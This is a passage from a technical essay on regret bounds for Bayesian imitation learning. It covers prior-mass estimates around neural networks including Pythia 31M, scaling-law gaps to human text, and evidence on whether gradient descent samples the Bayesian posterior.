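The last row requires a stronger assumption, that the target is a fixed hierarchy of smooth functions. For example, a clerk might judge a customer's mood from three features of an email and the email's urgency from three others, then combine such judgments in small groups. Kong and Kim show that the power then depends on the number of inputs to each function, not on the total number of inputs. The imitator does not need to know which inputs belong together.

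It does need a suitable network size, which depends on the smoothness of the target and on T. Kong and Kim remove the dependence on smoothness by putting a prior on the width r, proportional to exp(−(ln T)⁵ r²). This prior gives nearly the best possible rate as T goes to infinity, but with T = 1 million demonstrations, it makes a width of 10 about e^(50 million) times less likely than a width of 1.

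For independent demonstrations with two actions, Kong and Kim also prove that the posterior concentrates on networks whose action probabilities are close to the demonstrator's. With enough demonstrations, a single network drawn from the posterior is therefore safe on the kinds of inputs in the demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's log-odds stay within known limits. Limits of −5 and 5, for example, rule out a clerk who forwards fewer than about 7 emails in 1,000.

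### Infinitely wide networks

The box argument gives a weaker lower bound on prior mass as a network gets wider, because each additional weight reduces the prior mass of the box. But when many neurons feed into the output, their random contributions average out, and the distribution over functions can approach a simple limit.

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and K hidden neurons. Neuron k switches on when x exceeds a threshold bₖ, and the output, used as the log-odds of an action, is

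f(x) = (1/√K) Σₖ vₖ · [x > bₖ]

where the bracket is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 otherwise. The thresholds are uniform between 0 and 1 and the weights vₖ come from a standard bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint bell-curve distribution as K goes to infinity. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. In this network, the covariance between f(x) and f(y) is the smaller of x and y, so the limit is Brownian motion, the path of a randomly moving particle.

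In 2008, Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten developed a general theory of Gaussian process priors using what they called the concentration function. For a target f*, it gives the bound

−ln W(f within 2δ of f*) ≤ min { ½‖g‖² : g within δ of f* } − ln W(f within δ of 0)

The last term accounts for a random function having to stay close to zero, and ½‖g‖² accounts for moving the center from zero to g. The norm ‖g‖ acts like a number of standard deviations, and the argument for functions is the same as for a single number. If a single number has a standard normal prior, an interval centered at 3 has at least e^(−9/2) times the mass of an interval of the same width centered at 0, because the average of the densities at 3 + t and 3 − t is at least e^(−9/2) times the density at t.

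For Brownian motion, ‖g‖² is the integral of the squared slope of g. Suppose a clerk's log-odds of forwarding an email are 2x, where x is its urgency, so her probability of forwarding rises from 50 to 88 percent as x goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 2 everywhere, and moving the center from zero to this function adds 2 nats. Brownian motion stays within 0.28 of zero with probability about 2.6 in ten million, which contributes another 15.2 nats. The total is 17.2 nats for a radius of 0.01, even though the network has infinitely many weights. At the best radius for 10,000 demonstrations, about 0.004, the neighborhood bound is about 80 nats, or 0.008 per action. The total bound grows like √T.

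The penalty is larger for sharper rules. If the log-odds rise from 0 to 2 over an interval of width s and stay constant elsewhere, moving the center adds 2/s nats. For a clerk who changes her behavior within one hundredth of the urgency scale, this is 200 nats.

The smoothness of the prior also has to suit the target. Agapiou and Castillo (2023), in *Heavy-tailed Bayesian nonparametric adaptation*, give van der Vaart and van Zanten's rates for one-dimensional regression, where the observations are numbers with bell-curve noise. If the prior has smoothness α and the target has smoothness β, the posterior's distance from the target after n observations is of order

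- n^(−α/(1+2α)) when α ≤ β
- n^(−β/(1+2α)) when α ≥ β

Only α = β gives the best possible rate, and other researchers have proved that these rates cannot be improved for Gaussian processes. If the target's smoothness is unknown, the designer can make the prior's smoothness or scale random. But *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2026) cites results showing that even properly rescaled Gaussian processes may fail to exploit the structure of a hierarchical target. The infinite-width limit can therefore lose the advantage that made 1,000 inputs manageable for Kong and Kim's deep networks.

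Depth may restore some of the flexibility. When a finite network has Gaussian weights, its output has heavier tails the deeper the network is. Agapiou and colleagues describe these tails with an index p of about 2/L for a network of depth L, where p = 2 is Gaussian and p = 1 is Laplace. They then study a simpler prior, a sum of fixed basis functions whose independent random coefficients have tails of this kind. When the prior's smoothness α exceeds the target's smoothness β, the posterior's distance from the target after n observations is of order n^(−β/(1+2β+p(α−β))).

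| Prior smoothness α | Tail index p | Corresponding depth | Squared distance after a million observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0003 |

The target in the table has smoothness 1, and the figures ignore constants. An overly smooth prior with Gaussian tails gives a squared distance nearly 200 times the best one. With the tails of a ten-layer network, the factor is about 3. Heavy tails help because the prior probability of an unexpectedly large coefficient falls more slowly with its size.

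The comparison with depth is only suggestive, because the coefficients in this prior are independent, unlike those of a real deep network. The upper bounds also use a learning rate below 1. Agapiou and colleagues do prove a related result for actual networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The posterior adapts to any smoothness up to 2 if the weights are suitably heavy-tailed and the network has many more neurons than the best rate requires.

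Agapiou and Castillo bound the prior mass itself for still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution. They use a single prior over weighted sums of basis functions, which does not have to be tuned to the demonstrator's smoothness. For targets of any smoothness β, the negative log of the prior mass within nearly the best radius is of order n^(1/(2β+1)), up to logarithms. The bound on logit errors extends this result to two-action policies with one numeric input, provided that the demonstrator's inputs are not too concentrated in any small region.

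### Counting networks on a grid

Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer can approximate a special class of functions with a squared error of order 1/K, where K is the number of neurons. The power of K does not depend on the number of inputs. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Mixture Distributions* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) counts networks to turn a result of this kind into a bound for Bayesian prediction.

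Each neuron computes a smooth function, such as tanh, of a weighted sum of d inputs between −1 and 1. The absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. The target is V times an average of such neurons, possibly infinitely many, with positive or negative signs, where V is the target's variation.

We can approximate the target by drawing K neurons independently at random from this average and taking their mean. The expected squared error is at most V²/K, because averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K. At least one set of K neurons must do as well as the expectation, so there is a network with K neurons whose squared error is at most V²/K.

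McDonald and Barron's prior is uniform over networks whose weights are whole multiples of 1/M. Choosing one neuron's weights means distributing M units among 2d + 1 bins: a positive and a negative bin for each input, and one bin for unused units. This can be done in fewer than (2d + 1)^M ways, so each such network with K neurons has prior mass of at least (2d + 1)^(−MK). Rounding a network's weights to multiples of 1/M adds at most 20V²/M to the squared error.

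McDonald and Barron then apply the index of resolvability. For a demonstrator with two actions whose log-odds have variation V, the same argument and the δ²/8 bound give

regret per action ≤ MK ln(2d + 1)/T + (V²/8)(1/K + 20/M)

More neurons and a finer grid improve the approximation but reduce the prior weight of each network. With 1,000 inputs, a variation of 2 and a million demonstrated actions, the best choice is about 15 neurons and a grid spacing of 1/300. The prior weight then contributes about 34,000 nats, or 0.034 per action, and the approximation error adds 0.067, for a total of 0.10 per action. With a million inputs, the total rises only to 0.13, because it depends on the number of inputs only through the logarithm.

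The bound depends mainly on the assumption about variation. A neuron's weights add up to at most 1, so a target with low variation cannot respond strongly to many inputs separately. Suppose that each of 1,000 words, added alone to an ordinary email, would raise the clerk's log-odds of forwarding it by 2. If each word's input changes from −1 to 1 when the word appears, the variation must be at least 1,000. The approximation term is then above 2,500 nats even on a grid of 1/1,000, which makes the bound uninformative.

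The designer also has to know V. If the network's scale is lower than the target's variation, the error bound includes a term that adding neurons cannot remove. McDonald and Barron suggest a prior over a short list of scales, which adds only the logarithm of the list's length to the negative log prior mass.

For independent numeric observations with Gaussian noise of known variance, their bound on KL divergence is of order (ln d / T)^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. They also bound squared prediction error without assuming a known noise distribution. On any sequence of observations that the target generates without noise, the average squared-error regret is of order (ln d / T)^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. This result uses a learning rate that falls as T grows.

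The network with the lowest squared error on the data would achieve a power of ½, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in reasonable time. McDonald and Barron accept the slower rates because they hope to sample from the posterior efficiently, although their sampling theorem so far applies to a continuous prior rather than the grid.

### Why these results do not cover a transformer imitating a person

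Current language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. The theorems above concern simpler networks and targets.

| Prior | Assumption about the target | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected network | Smooth function of d numbers, with bounded log-odds | T^(d/(2β+d)), up to logarithms |
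| Gaussian process with one input | Smoothness at least α | T^(1/(1+2α)) |
| Grid of networks with one hidden layer | Variation at most V | T^(2/3) (ln d)^(1/3) |

All three results assume a fixed-length list of numbers as input, but a transformer's input is a history that grows during the run. With 1,000 words and 1,000 numbers per word, the input has a million dimensions, and smoothness alone gives no useful bound. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the right reply. People may well build their decisions from simpler judgments, as the hierarchical theorem requires, but nobody has shown that a person's policy has such a structure with known smoothness, or that the policy's variation is small.

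Recent work on transformers mostly puts the prior on the data distribution or the function being learned, not on the network's weights. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input. Its posterior contraction theorem requires enough prior mass near the truth, but that prior is over the distributions that generate the examples. *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (2026) proves that a posterior over regression functions adapts to unknown smoothness, with the usual error exponent β/(2β + d). Neither paper measures the volume of transformer weights that produce a given policy.

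*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) comes closer to the question by approximating the probability that a Bayesian attention network assigns to a set of training labels. The negative log of that probability is the Bayes mixture's total log loss. The approximation balances fit to the labels against a KL term that pulls each layer toward its Gaussian process limit. It does not give a lower bound on the prior mass near a person's policy.

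The box argument, by contrast, applies to a transformer once someone exhibits weights that bring it close to the demonstrator and shows how far those weights can move while it stays close. Suppose such weights exist for a model with a billion of them, and each can move by 0.001 and contributes 7.6 nats, as in the small network. The total is then 7.6 billion nats, about 11 times the figure for a billion-bit program, the length suggested by Landauer's estimate of human memory. Reducing the prior-mass term to 0.01 nats per action would take 760 billion demonstrated actions, or about 24,000 years at one per second.

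That figure could be far too high. A box allows each weight only a small independent movement, but a transformer's weights may be able to move a long way together in many directions without changing the policy much. The learning coefficient measures this effect for very small neighborhoods.

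## How much prior mass has been measured around trained networks?

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the prior mass around trained networks without using a box of weights. Scherlis and Belrose moved all of a trained network's weights at once and recorded how far they could go before its predictions changed noticeably. One of their networks was Pythia 31M, a small model from a public family, so we now have an estimate of W(B_ε) for a real language model.

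### Searching for the edge of the neighborhood

Scherlis and Belrose call the trained network at the center the anchor. Their prior is the distribution used to draw the initial weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. For any other setting of the weights, they compute the KL divergence from the anchor's predictions to the new network's, averaged over a set of inputs. A setting belongs to the neighborhood if this divergence stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats, all along the straight line from the anchor to that setting. This definition leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space, such as copies with reordered neurons, so the neighborhood's mass is a lower bound on that of the full B_ε.

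The neighborhood has as many dimensions as the network has weights, n. To find its size, the method picks a random direction u and uses binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. If S is the surface area of a ball of radius one in n dimensions, then

volume = (S/n) × average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions

A neighborhood's plain volume can be infinite. In one experiment, for example, some pixels of the digit images are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore add up the prior density along each line, which gives every neighborhood a finite mass.

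### Why the estimates are usually too low

Pythia 31M has about 30.5 million weights. In that many dimensions, a direction whose radius is one part in 100,000 larger than another's contributes about e³⁰⁵ times as much to the average. The true average therefore depends on rare directions that a sample of 100 or 1,000 will almost certainly miss.

Suppose the weights can move by 0.1 along half of the neighborhood's axes and by only 0.001 along the other half. The volume depends on the geometric mean of these distances, which is 0.01. But a random direction moves the weights along all the axes at once, so it leaves the neighborhood at a distance of about 0.0014 because of the short axes. The volume estimate is then too low by a factor of seven per weight, which adds about 60 million nats to −ln W for a network of Pythia 31M's size.

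Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimator is correct on average and never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true mass by a factor of 10ᵐ with probability at most 10⁻ᵐ. Even an overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude, which has probability at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would make no visible difference, because individual samples differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. An underestimate weakens the regret bound but leaves it true.

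Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling to reduce the underestimate. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches it toward the flatter directions, then divide by the n-th power of the stretched vector's length to correct for the uneven sampling. If the neighborhood were an ellipsoid and the matrix matched its axes, every sample would give the exact volume.

The ideal matrix comes from the second derivatives of the divergence, which require too much computation for a large network. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which can serve as a substitute. On the smallest network, Adam's averages worked about as well as each weight's own exact second derivative. The full matrix of second derivatives hardly helped, which surprised the researchers.

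### Three networks, over training and after poisoning

The smallest network has 4,810 weights and classifies handwritten digits. The second, a version of the image model ConvNeXt, has 3.4 million weights and classifies small photographs. The third is Pythia 31M, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Scherlis and Belrose computed the divergence on 773 digits, 1,024 photographs and 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens in all.

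The sample of 20 passages is small for a language model. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*). At least 39,000 of them never occur in the sample, so the weights that encode those tokens as inputs cannot affect the measured divergence. The protection against overestimates therefore applies to the neighborhood defined by these passages, which may be larger than the one defined by all text.

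The prior mass around Pythia fell sharply early in training and then declined smoothly. The more a network has learned, the less prior mass surrounds it and the larger the regret bound for imitating it.

For the photograph classifier, the researchers also trained a "poisoned" version with an extra objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. This network fit the training data but did badly on new images. Its mass was larger than the normal network's for much of training, because the extra objective slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps its mass dropped below the normal network's, just as its losses on the validation and poison images separated sharply. The difference in mass appeared without using any of the poison images, and even on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. This fits the idea that the initialization prior favors networks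 that generalize, although whether training picks networks in proportion to their mass is a separate question.

Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

### Pythia 31M in the regret bound

For Pythia 31M at a cutoff of 0.01 nats, the estimated mass is 10 to the power −3.6 × 10⁸. Its negative logarithm is about 829 million nats, or 27 nats per weight. Scherlis and Belrose do not use this figure in a regret bound, and the calculations below are not theirs.

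Let the demonstrator be Pythia 31M itself. At each point in a human-written text, it picks a next token at random from its own predicted probabilities. The imitator is a Bayes mixture over all networks of the same shape, with the initialization distribution as its prior. Then

regret per token ≤ 829 million/T + 0.01

The prior-mass term falls to 0.01 nats per token after about 83 billion demonstrated tokens. Pythia's training run used 300 billion tokens. After that many demonstrated tokens, the prior-mass term is 0.0028 nats per token and the whole bound is 0.0128.

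A smaller radius ε gives a better bound. When Scherlis and Belrose varied ε, the prior mass around Pythia shrank roughly in proportion to ε^(n/2), as it would for a smooth family with n parameters. Pythia has 30.5 million weights, so each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 35 million nats to the negative log of the mass, only 4 percent of the original figure.

| Radius | Prior-mass term, in millions of nats | Bound per token after 300 billion tokens |
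|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 829 | 0.0128 |
| 0.001 | 864 | 0.0039 |
| 0.0001 | 899 | 0.0031 |
| 0.00001 | 934 | 0.0031 |

The best radius is about 0.00005. The bound still totals about 3 nats over 1,000 tokens, which would allow the imitator a 95 percent chance of doing something the demonstrator never does. Reducing the total to 0.02 nats would take about 50 trillion demonstrated tokens.

The table assumes that the measured slope continues to smaller radii. For the photograph classifier, it held from 0.01 down to 0.00001, below which rounding errors spoiled the search. The slope may also come partly from the method. If half of a network's n weights had no effect, the true exponent would be n/4, but a random direction would still change the weights that do have an effect, so the uncorrected estimate would shrink as ε^(n/2). Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the slope may also come from their use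 of KL divergence instead of training loss, and from a Gaussian prior that limits how much flat directions can contribute. If the true exponent is below n/2, shrinking the radius reduces the prior mass by less than the table shows.

### What 16-bit storage shows about the prior

A file that stores each of Pythia 31M's weights in 16 bits has 488 million bits, or 338 million nats. A prior that gives equal probability to every file of this length assigns each one a weight of e to the minus 338 million. If the demonstrator is the network in one of these files, the textbook bound applies with a radius of zero, and regret is at most 0.01 nats per token after 34 billion tokens.

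This prior contains no information about language or about what training does to weights. Yet its prior-mass term is less than half the measured one, even though the measured one allows an error of 0.01 nats per token. The estimate of the prior mass may be far too low, or training may move some weights many standard deviations away from their initial distribution, where the prior density is tiny. The measurement cannot distinguish between these explanations.

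In either case, the figure of 829 million nats for imitating Pythia 31M depends on the prior, which the designer can choose. A distribution that works well for initializing training may not describe the trained weights well.

### The gap between a network and human text

So far the demonstrator has been a network with the same architecture as the candidates. To apply the bound to people, we need to know how far the nearest network is from them.

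A model's average log loss on human text contains this information, because it is the per-step divergence plus the text's entropy, the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the writers' probabilities. Nobody can observe the entropy directly, but researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes:

L(N) = E + A/N^η

N is the number of parameters, E is the estimated entropy, and A/N^η is the part that shrinks as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted such curves to the losses of public models on English web text collected in August 2026, using recent text to reduce overlap with the models' training data. Their best estimate of E is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. A model's gap is its measured loss minus E. One Pythia token covers 4.7 bytes on average in their sample, so multiplying by 4.7 converts nats per byte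 to nats per token.

| Model | Loss per byte | Gap per token | Range | Gap over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 31M | 0.823 | 2.4 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 2,400 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 370 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.35 | 77 |

The lower end of DeepSeek's range is zero because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped their estimate of E at the lowest loss any tested model had reached, which was DeepSeek's.

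The gaps depend heavily on the floor, E, which might be much lower. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the usual formula with a rival law whose fitted floor is close to zero, and argues that a long enough passage is usually unique, so its recorded continuation is certain. With a floor of zero, the gap would be 3.9 nats per token for Pythia 31M and 1.6 for DeepSeek. But this argument doesn't show that the writer's choice was certain, because whoever wrote a passage that occurs only once might easily have continued it differently. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) supports a positive floor, at least for Pythia. Leaving out the floor raised the squared error of its fit almost tenfold and changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

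A measured gap is also only an upper estimate of the approximation gap ε₀ at that model size, because training may have missed better weights. The demonstrator is whoever wrote each page, so the gap describes many people rather than one. The model has to infer each page's author from at most about 1,000 tokens of context.

A Bayes mixture could in principle beat all its members, as it did for the fair-coin demonstrator. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of nine separately trained copies of Pythia 31M, which lowered the loss by 0.18 nats per token, or about 8 percent of the gap. Most of the copies' errors are therefore shared and do not cancel.

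### The smallest usable radius

A neighborhood of human text contains Pythia 31M only if its radius is at least 2.4 nats per token, 240 times the radius of the neighborhood that Scherlis and Belrose measured. Their mass estimate does not automatically carry over to human text. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a network within 0.01 nats of Pythia could have a loss on human text that differs from Pythia's by more than 0.01 nats. The bound for a human demonstrator requires the mass of all weights with a low enough loss on her text. Scherlis and Belrose define such loss neighborhoods but estimate the mass only of KL neighborhoods.

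If the networks around Pythia 31M have nearly the same loss as Pythia, the bound after 300 billion tokens of human text is about 2.4 nats per token, and prior mass accounts for only about a thousandth of it. The bound is lower than the divergence from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is about 9.3 nats.

Over 1,000 tokens, the only gap in the table that could give a useful guarantee about events is DeepSeek's, and only if the floor is at the very top of its range. To guarantee that the imitator has less than a 2 percent chance of doing something the demonstrator never does, the total divergence must be no more than about 0.02 nats. At DeepSeek's central estimate, the divergence reaches that limit in a quarter of a token. Staying within it for 1,000 tokens would require a gap about 3,900 times smaller. Even on the steepest fitted curve, which has an exponent of 0.313, shrinking the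 gap that much would take about 300 billion times as many parameters.

Much of the remaining divergence may come from harmless choices of wording, so a guarantee for a long run would need a measure that distinguishes these from harmful actions.

### Learning coefficients for larger models

The learning coefficient λ describes how prior mass shrinks with the radius. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, with results on the order of hundreds. If λ were 300, λ ln T would be about 7,900 nats after T = 300 billion tokens, roughly 100,000 times less than the prior-mass term for the much smaller Pythia 31M.

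Urdshals and colleagues list these values as unrealistic. Their method draws weights at random near the trained ones, favoring weights with low loss, and multiplies the average rise in loss by a constant they set to 30. A coefficient of 150 means that the sampled networks' average loss is about 5 nats per token higher than the trained network's. Such networks predict text far worse than the original, so the estimate does not describe a neighborhood with a radius anywhere near 0.01.

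Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found the same difficulty in Pythia-1B. Under the standard settings, the random draws move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. Settings tight enough to preserve the predictions return only the prior. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate is

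½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, r is the width of the prior around the trained weights, and τ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. A direction contributes nearly one half if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if its curvature is well below that. With a low τ or a narrow prior, most of the directions that matter at a small radius therefore contribute almost nothing. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling only weights that preserve the model's predictions, but they study one component at a time on a bracket-matching task, so they do not measure the mass around the whole model.

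The estimates are more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by half a nat. Over much of training, the number of values needed to stay within that limit increased almost perfectly in line with the estimated coefficient. In their theory, the leading term in the number of bits needed to store the whole model is λ log₂(1/ε), where λ is the coefficient and ε is the allowed rise in loss. With λ at 300 and ε at half a nat, this term is only 300 bits for billions of weights, another sign that the estimates are far too low in absolute terms.

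Knowing the learning coefficient λ exactly would still leave most of the prior-mass term unknown. Prior mass scales as W(B_ε) ≈ cε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, and λ does not determine the constant c. For Pythia 31M at a radius of 0.01, the measured slope accounts for about 70 million of the 829 million nats, and the constant accounts for the other 759 million.

### Code lengths from the loss curve

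Training losses give another estimate of how much a network has learned. If a network sees each piece of data once and predicts it before learning from it, its total log loss is the length of a code for the data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, subtract the loss that the final network would have had. This leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level, which they use as a simple estimate of the information that went into the weights. A more rigorous version adds up the KL divergence between a teacher network and a student.

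The area is the training run's regret relative to its own final network, so it has the same units as the neighborhood bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this kind of regret bounds a description length for the trained weights from above. The description length is relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces on the given inputs, so it does not measure mass under the initialization prior.

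*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports such areas for a network with 0.69 million parameters trained on synthetic data. Summed over 5,000 steps, the area was 843 nats per token for a simple procedural data source and 1,659 for one that an automated search had optimized. Each step contained at most 4,096 tokens, so the totals are at most 3.5 million and 6.8 million nats, or about 5 and 10 nats per weight, compared with an estimated 27 for Pythia 31M. The comparison is rough because the network is 44 times smaller than Pythia 31M and its data are much simpler than human text.

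### A pretrained model as the prior

The regret bound holds for any prior that the designer fixes before the demonstrations begin, including one built from a pretrained model. An imitator that starts from such a model has already learned general knowledge of language from other people's text, so its prior-mass term covers only how the demonstrator differs from the model's predictions.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. They looked for short programs that reach a given score on the task. The programs can use the model's weights, which don't count toward their length. A program might also contain a few compressed training examples, a small set of additional weights or a compressed prompt, all of which do count. They tested models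 with between 3 and 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions.

Programs of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) performed strongly on some of the tasks. Under a program-length prior, a program of that size has a negative log prior mass of about 830,000 nats, a thousandth of the estimate for Pythia 31M under its initialization prior. The prior-mass term would fall to 0.01 nats per action after 83 million demonstrated actions.

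The required length depends on the model's earlier training. With models that had only been pretrained, Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed programs of megabytes (about 5.5 million nats each) to gigabytes (about 5.5 billion nats each) to reach the best scores. Further training on instructions and similar data shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. Urdshals and colleagues cite an even smaller adaptation, which achieved 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning by adjusting 200 parameters of a 335-million-parameter model. At 16 bits each, those parameters take about 2,200 nats.

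These studies measure task scores, not divergence from a demonstrator. A program that solves most math problems may still assign very different probabilities to actions than a particular person would, especially to rare actions. The 151 kilobytes therefore don't measure the information needed to specify a small neighborhood around any demonstrator.

For human text in general, a pretrained prior can make the prior-mass term very small. Suppose half of the prior's weight is on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base exactly as released. The Bayesian predictor's regret on T tokens of new human text is then at most ln 2 plus the model's total gap over those tokens, or about 0.7 + 0.08T nats at the central estimate of the floor. By the ninth token, the total gap is larger than the prior-mass term.

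## Does the bound hold for a network trained by gradient descent?

The neighborhood bound applies to the Bayes mixture, which averages a network's predictions over every setting of its weights. Nobody can compute that average for a large network. Engineers instead train a single network by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each adjustment from a small batch of data. The bound covers the trained network only if its predictions stay close to the mixture's.

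### What a substitute adds to the regret

Let q be any predictor that takes the place of the mixture ξ. Then

regret of q = regret of ξ + average of ln [P(h | ξ) / P(h | q)]

where the average is over the demonstrator's histories. If q gives every history at least a fraction c of the mixture's probability, the last term is at most ln(1/c), however long the run. For example, suppose a program computes the mixture with a slightly wrong prior that gives each policy at least a thousandth of its intended weight. Then c is 0.001, and regret rises by at most 6.9 nats in total.

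If q's log loss instead exceeds the mixture's by an average of η nats per step, regret rises by Tη over T steps. With η = 0.01, the increase is 100 nats after 10,000 actions, while the mixture's regret for the rate-0.3 demonstrator is 4.0 nats. Over 300 billion tokens, the increase is 3 billion nats, more than three times the prior-mass term estimated for Pythia 31M.

Errors in the posterior can therefore increase the loss much more than errors in the prior. A prior that is wrong by a factor of ten adds at most 2.3 nats to the total loss, but an algorithm that approximates the posterior afresh before every action, and is off by a factor of ten each time, can add up to 2.3 nats at every step.

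Relying on one candidate at a time also raises the log loss. If the imitator of the rate-0.3 demonstrator draws a single rate from its posterior before each action, its regret after 10,000 actions is about 8.8 nats instead of 4.0. If it uses the observed share of A's, its regret is infinite, because if the first action is A, it then gives B probability zero. This problem can last longer when there are more possible actions. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) found that observed frequencies still gave probability zero to some possible symbol in 75 percent of their test cases with 16 examples.

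However, a single network drawn from the posterior gives events in an unassisted run the same probability, on average over draws, as the mixture does. If training made such a draw, the limits on these events would still hold, provided that the probability includes the randomness of training. A 2 percent limit could then mean a 2 percent chance of getting a network that deletes accounts in every run.

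### Does training sample from the posterior?

The best-known evidence that the bound roughly holds comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time starting from new random weights and stopping when it classified every training image correctly. After each run, they recorded its labels for 100 test images, and they counted each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labelings as a different function.

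For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Bayesian posterior, using the Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 percent of the trained networks and 99.96 percent of the posterior draws. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior, and a few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each sample. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior. Other optimizers and several other small classification tasks gave similar results.

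This agreement is impressive but too coarse for the guarantees considered here. About 2.3 percent of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws, which is already more than the 2 percent limit on forbidden events. The comparison also counted two networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 images, even if they differed elsewhere. The labels contained no randomness, unlike a person's actions, and the Gaussian process only approximates the actual network's posterior.

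Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the "volume hypothesis", the idea that how much of weight space a network occupies explains whether training finds it. The strongest version says that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which they think is likely false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each gradient step, samples the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD has the further problem that its weights don't follow the posterior even within a single low-loss region when the loss there curves more steeply in some directions than in others.

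They find a weaker hypothesis more realistic. Under it, training reaches a given set of low-loss networks with probability proportional to the prior mass of the set's basin, which is the region of weight space from which training flows down to that set. But a large basin can lead to a small set. Suppose two basins have equal prior mass, but one leads to a set with 100 times the volume of the other. If all the networks in both sets fit the demonstrations equally well, the smaller set gets about 1 percent of the posterior probability, yet training ends there half the time. If the networks in that set are the dangerous ones, the weaker hypothesis offers little protection.

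### Newer evidence on the volume hypothesis

The most direct test is Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. When the labels contain no randomness, this samples exactly from the posterior, but it is feasible only for tiny data sets. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used it with up to 32 training examples. Wider networks generalized better when SGD trained them, but not when Guess and Check chose the weights. Depth had similar effects on networks found by either method.

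*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results on larger data sets. The researchers used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has a given training loss and test performance. Across four tasks, the most common kinds of low-loss network generally did at least as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. The advantage was smaller for wide networks.

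In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their algorithm takes a random walk through weight settings and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. They infer how many settings have each accuracy from the amount of steering needed to visit all levels equally often. The longest run took almost four weeks.

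| Training images | Handwritten digits: random | Handwritten digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

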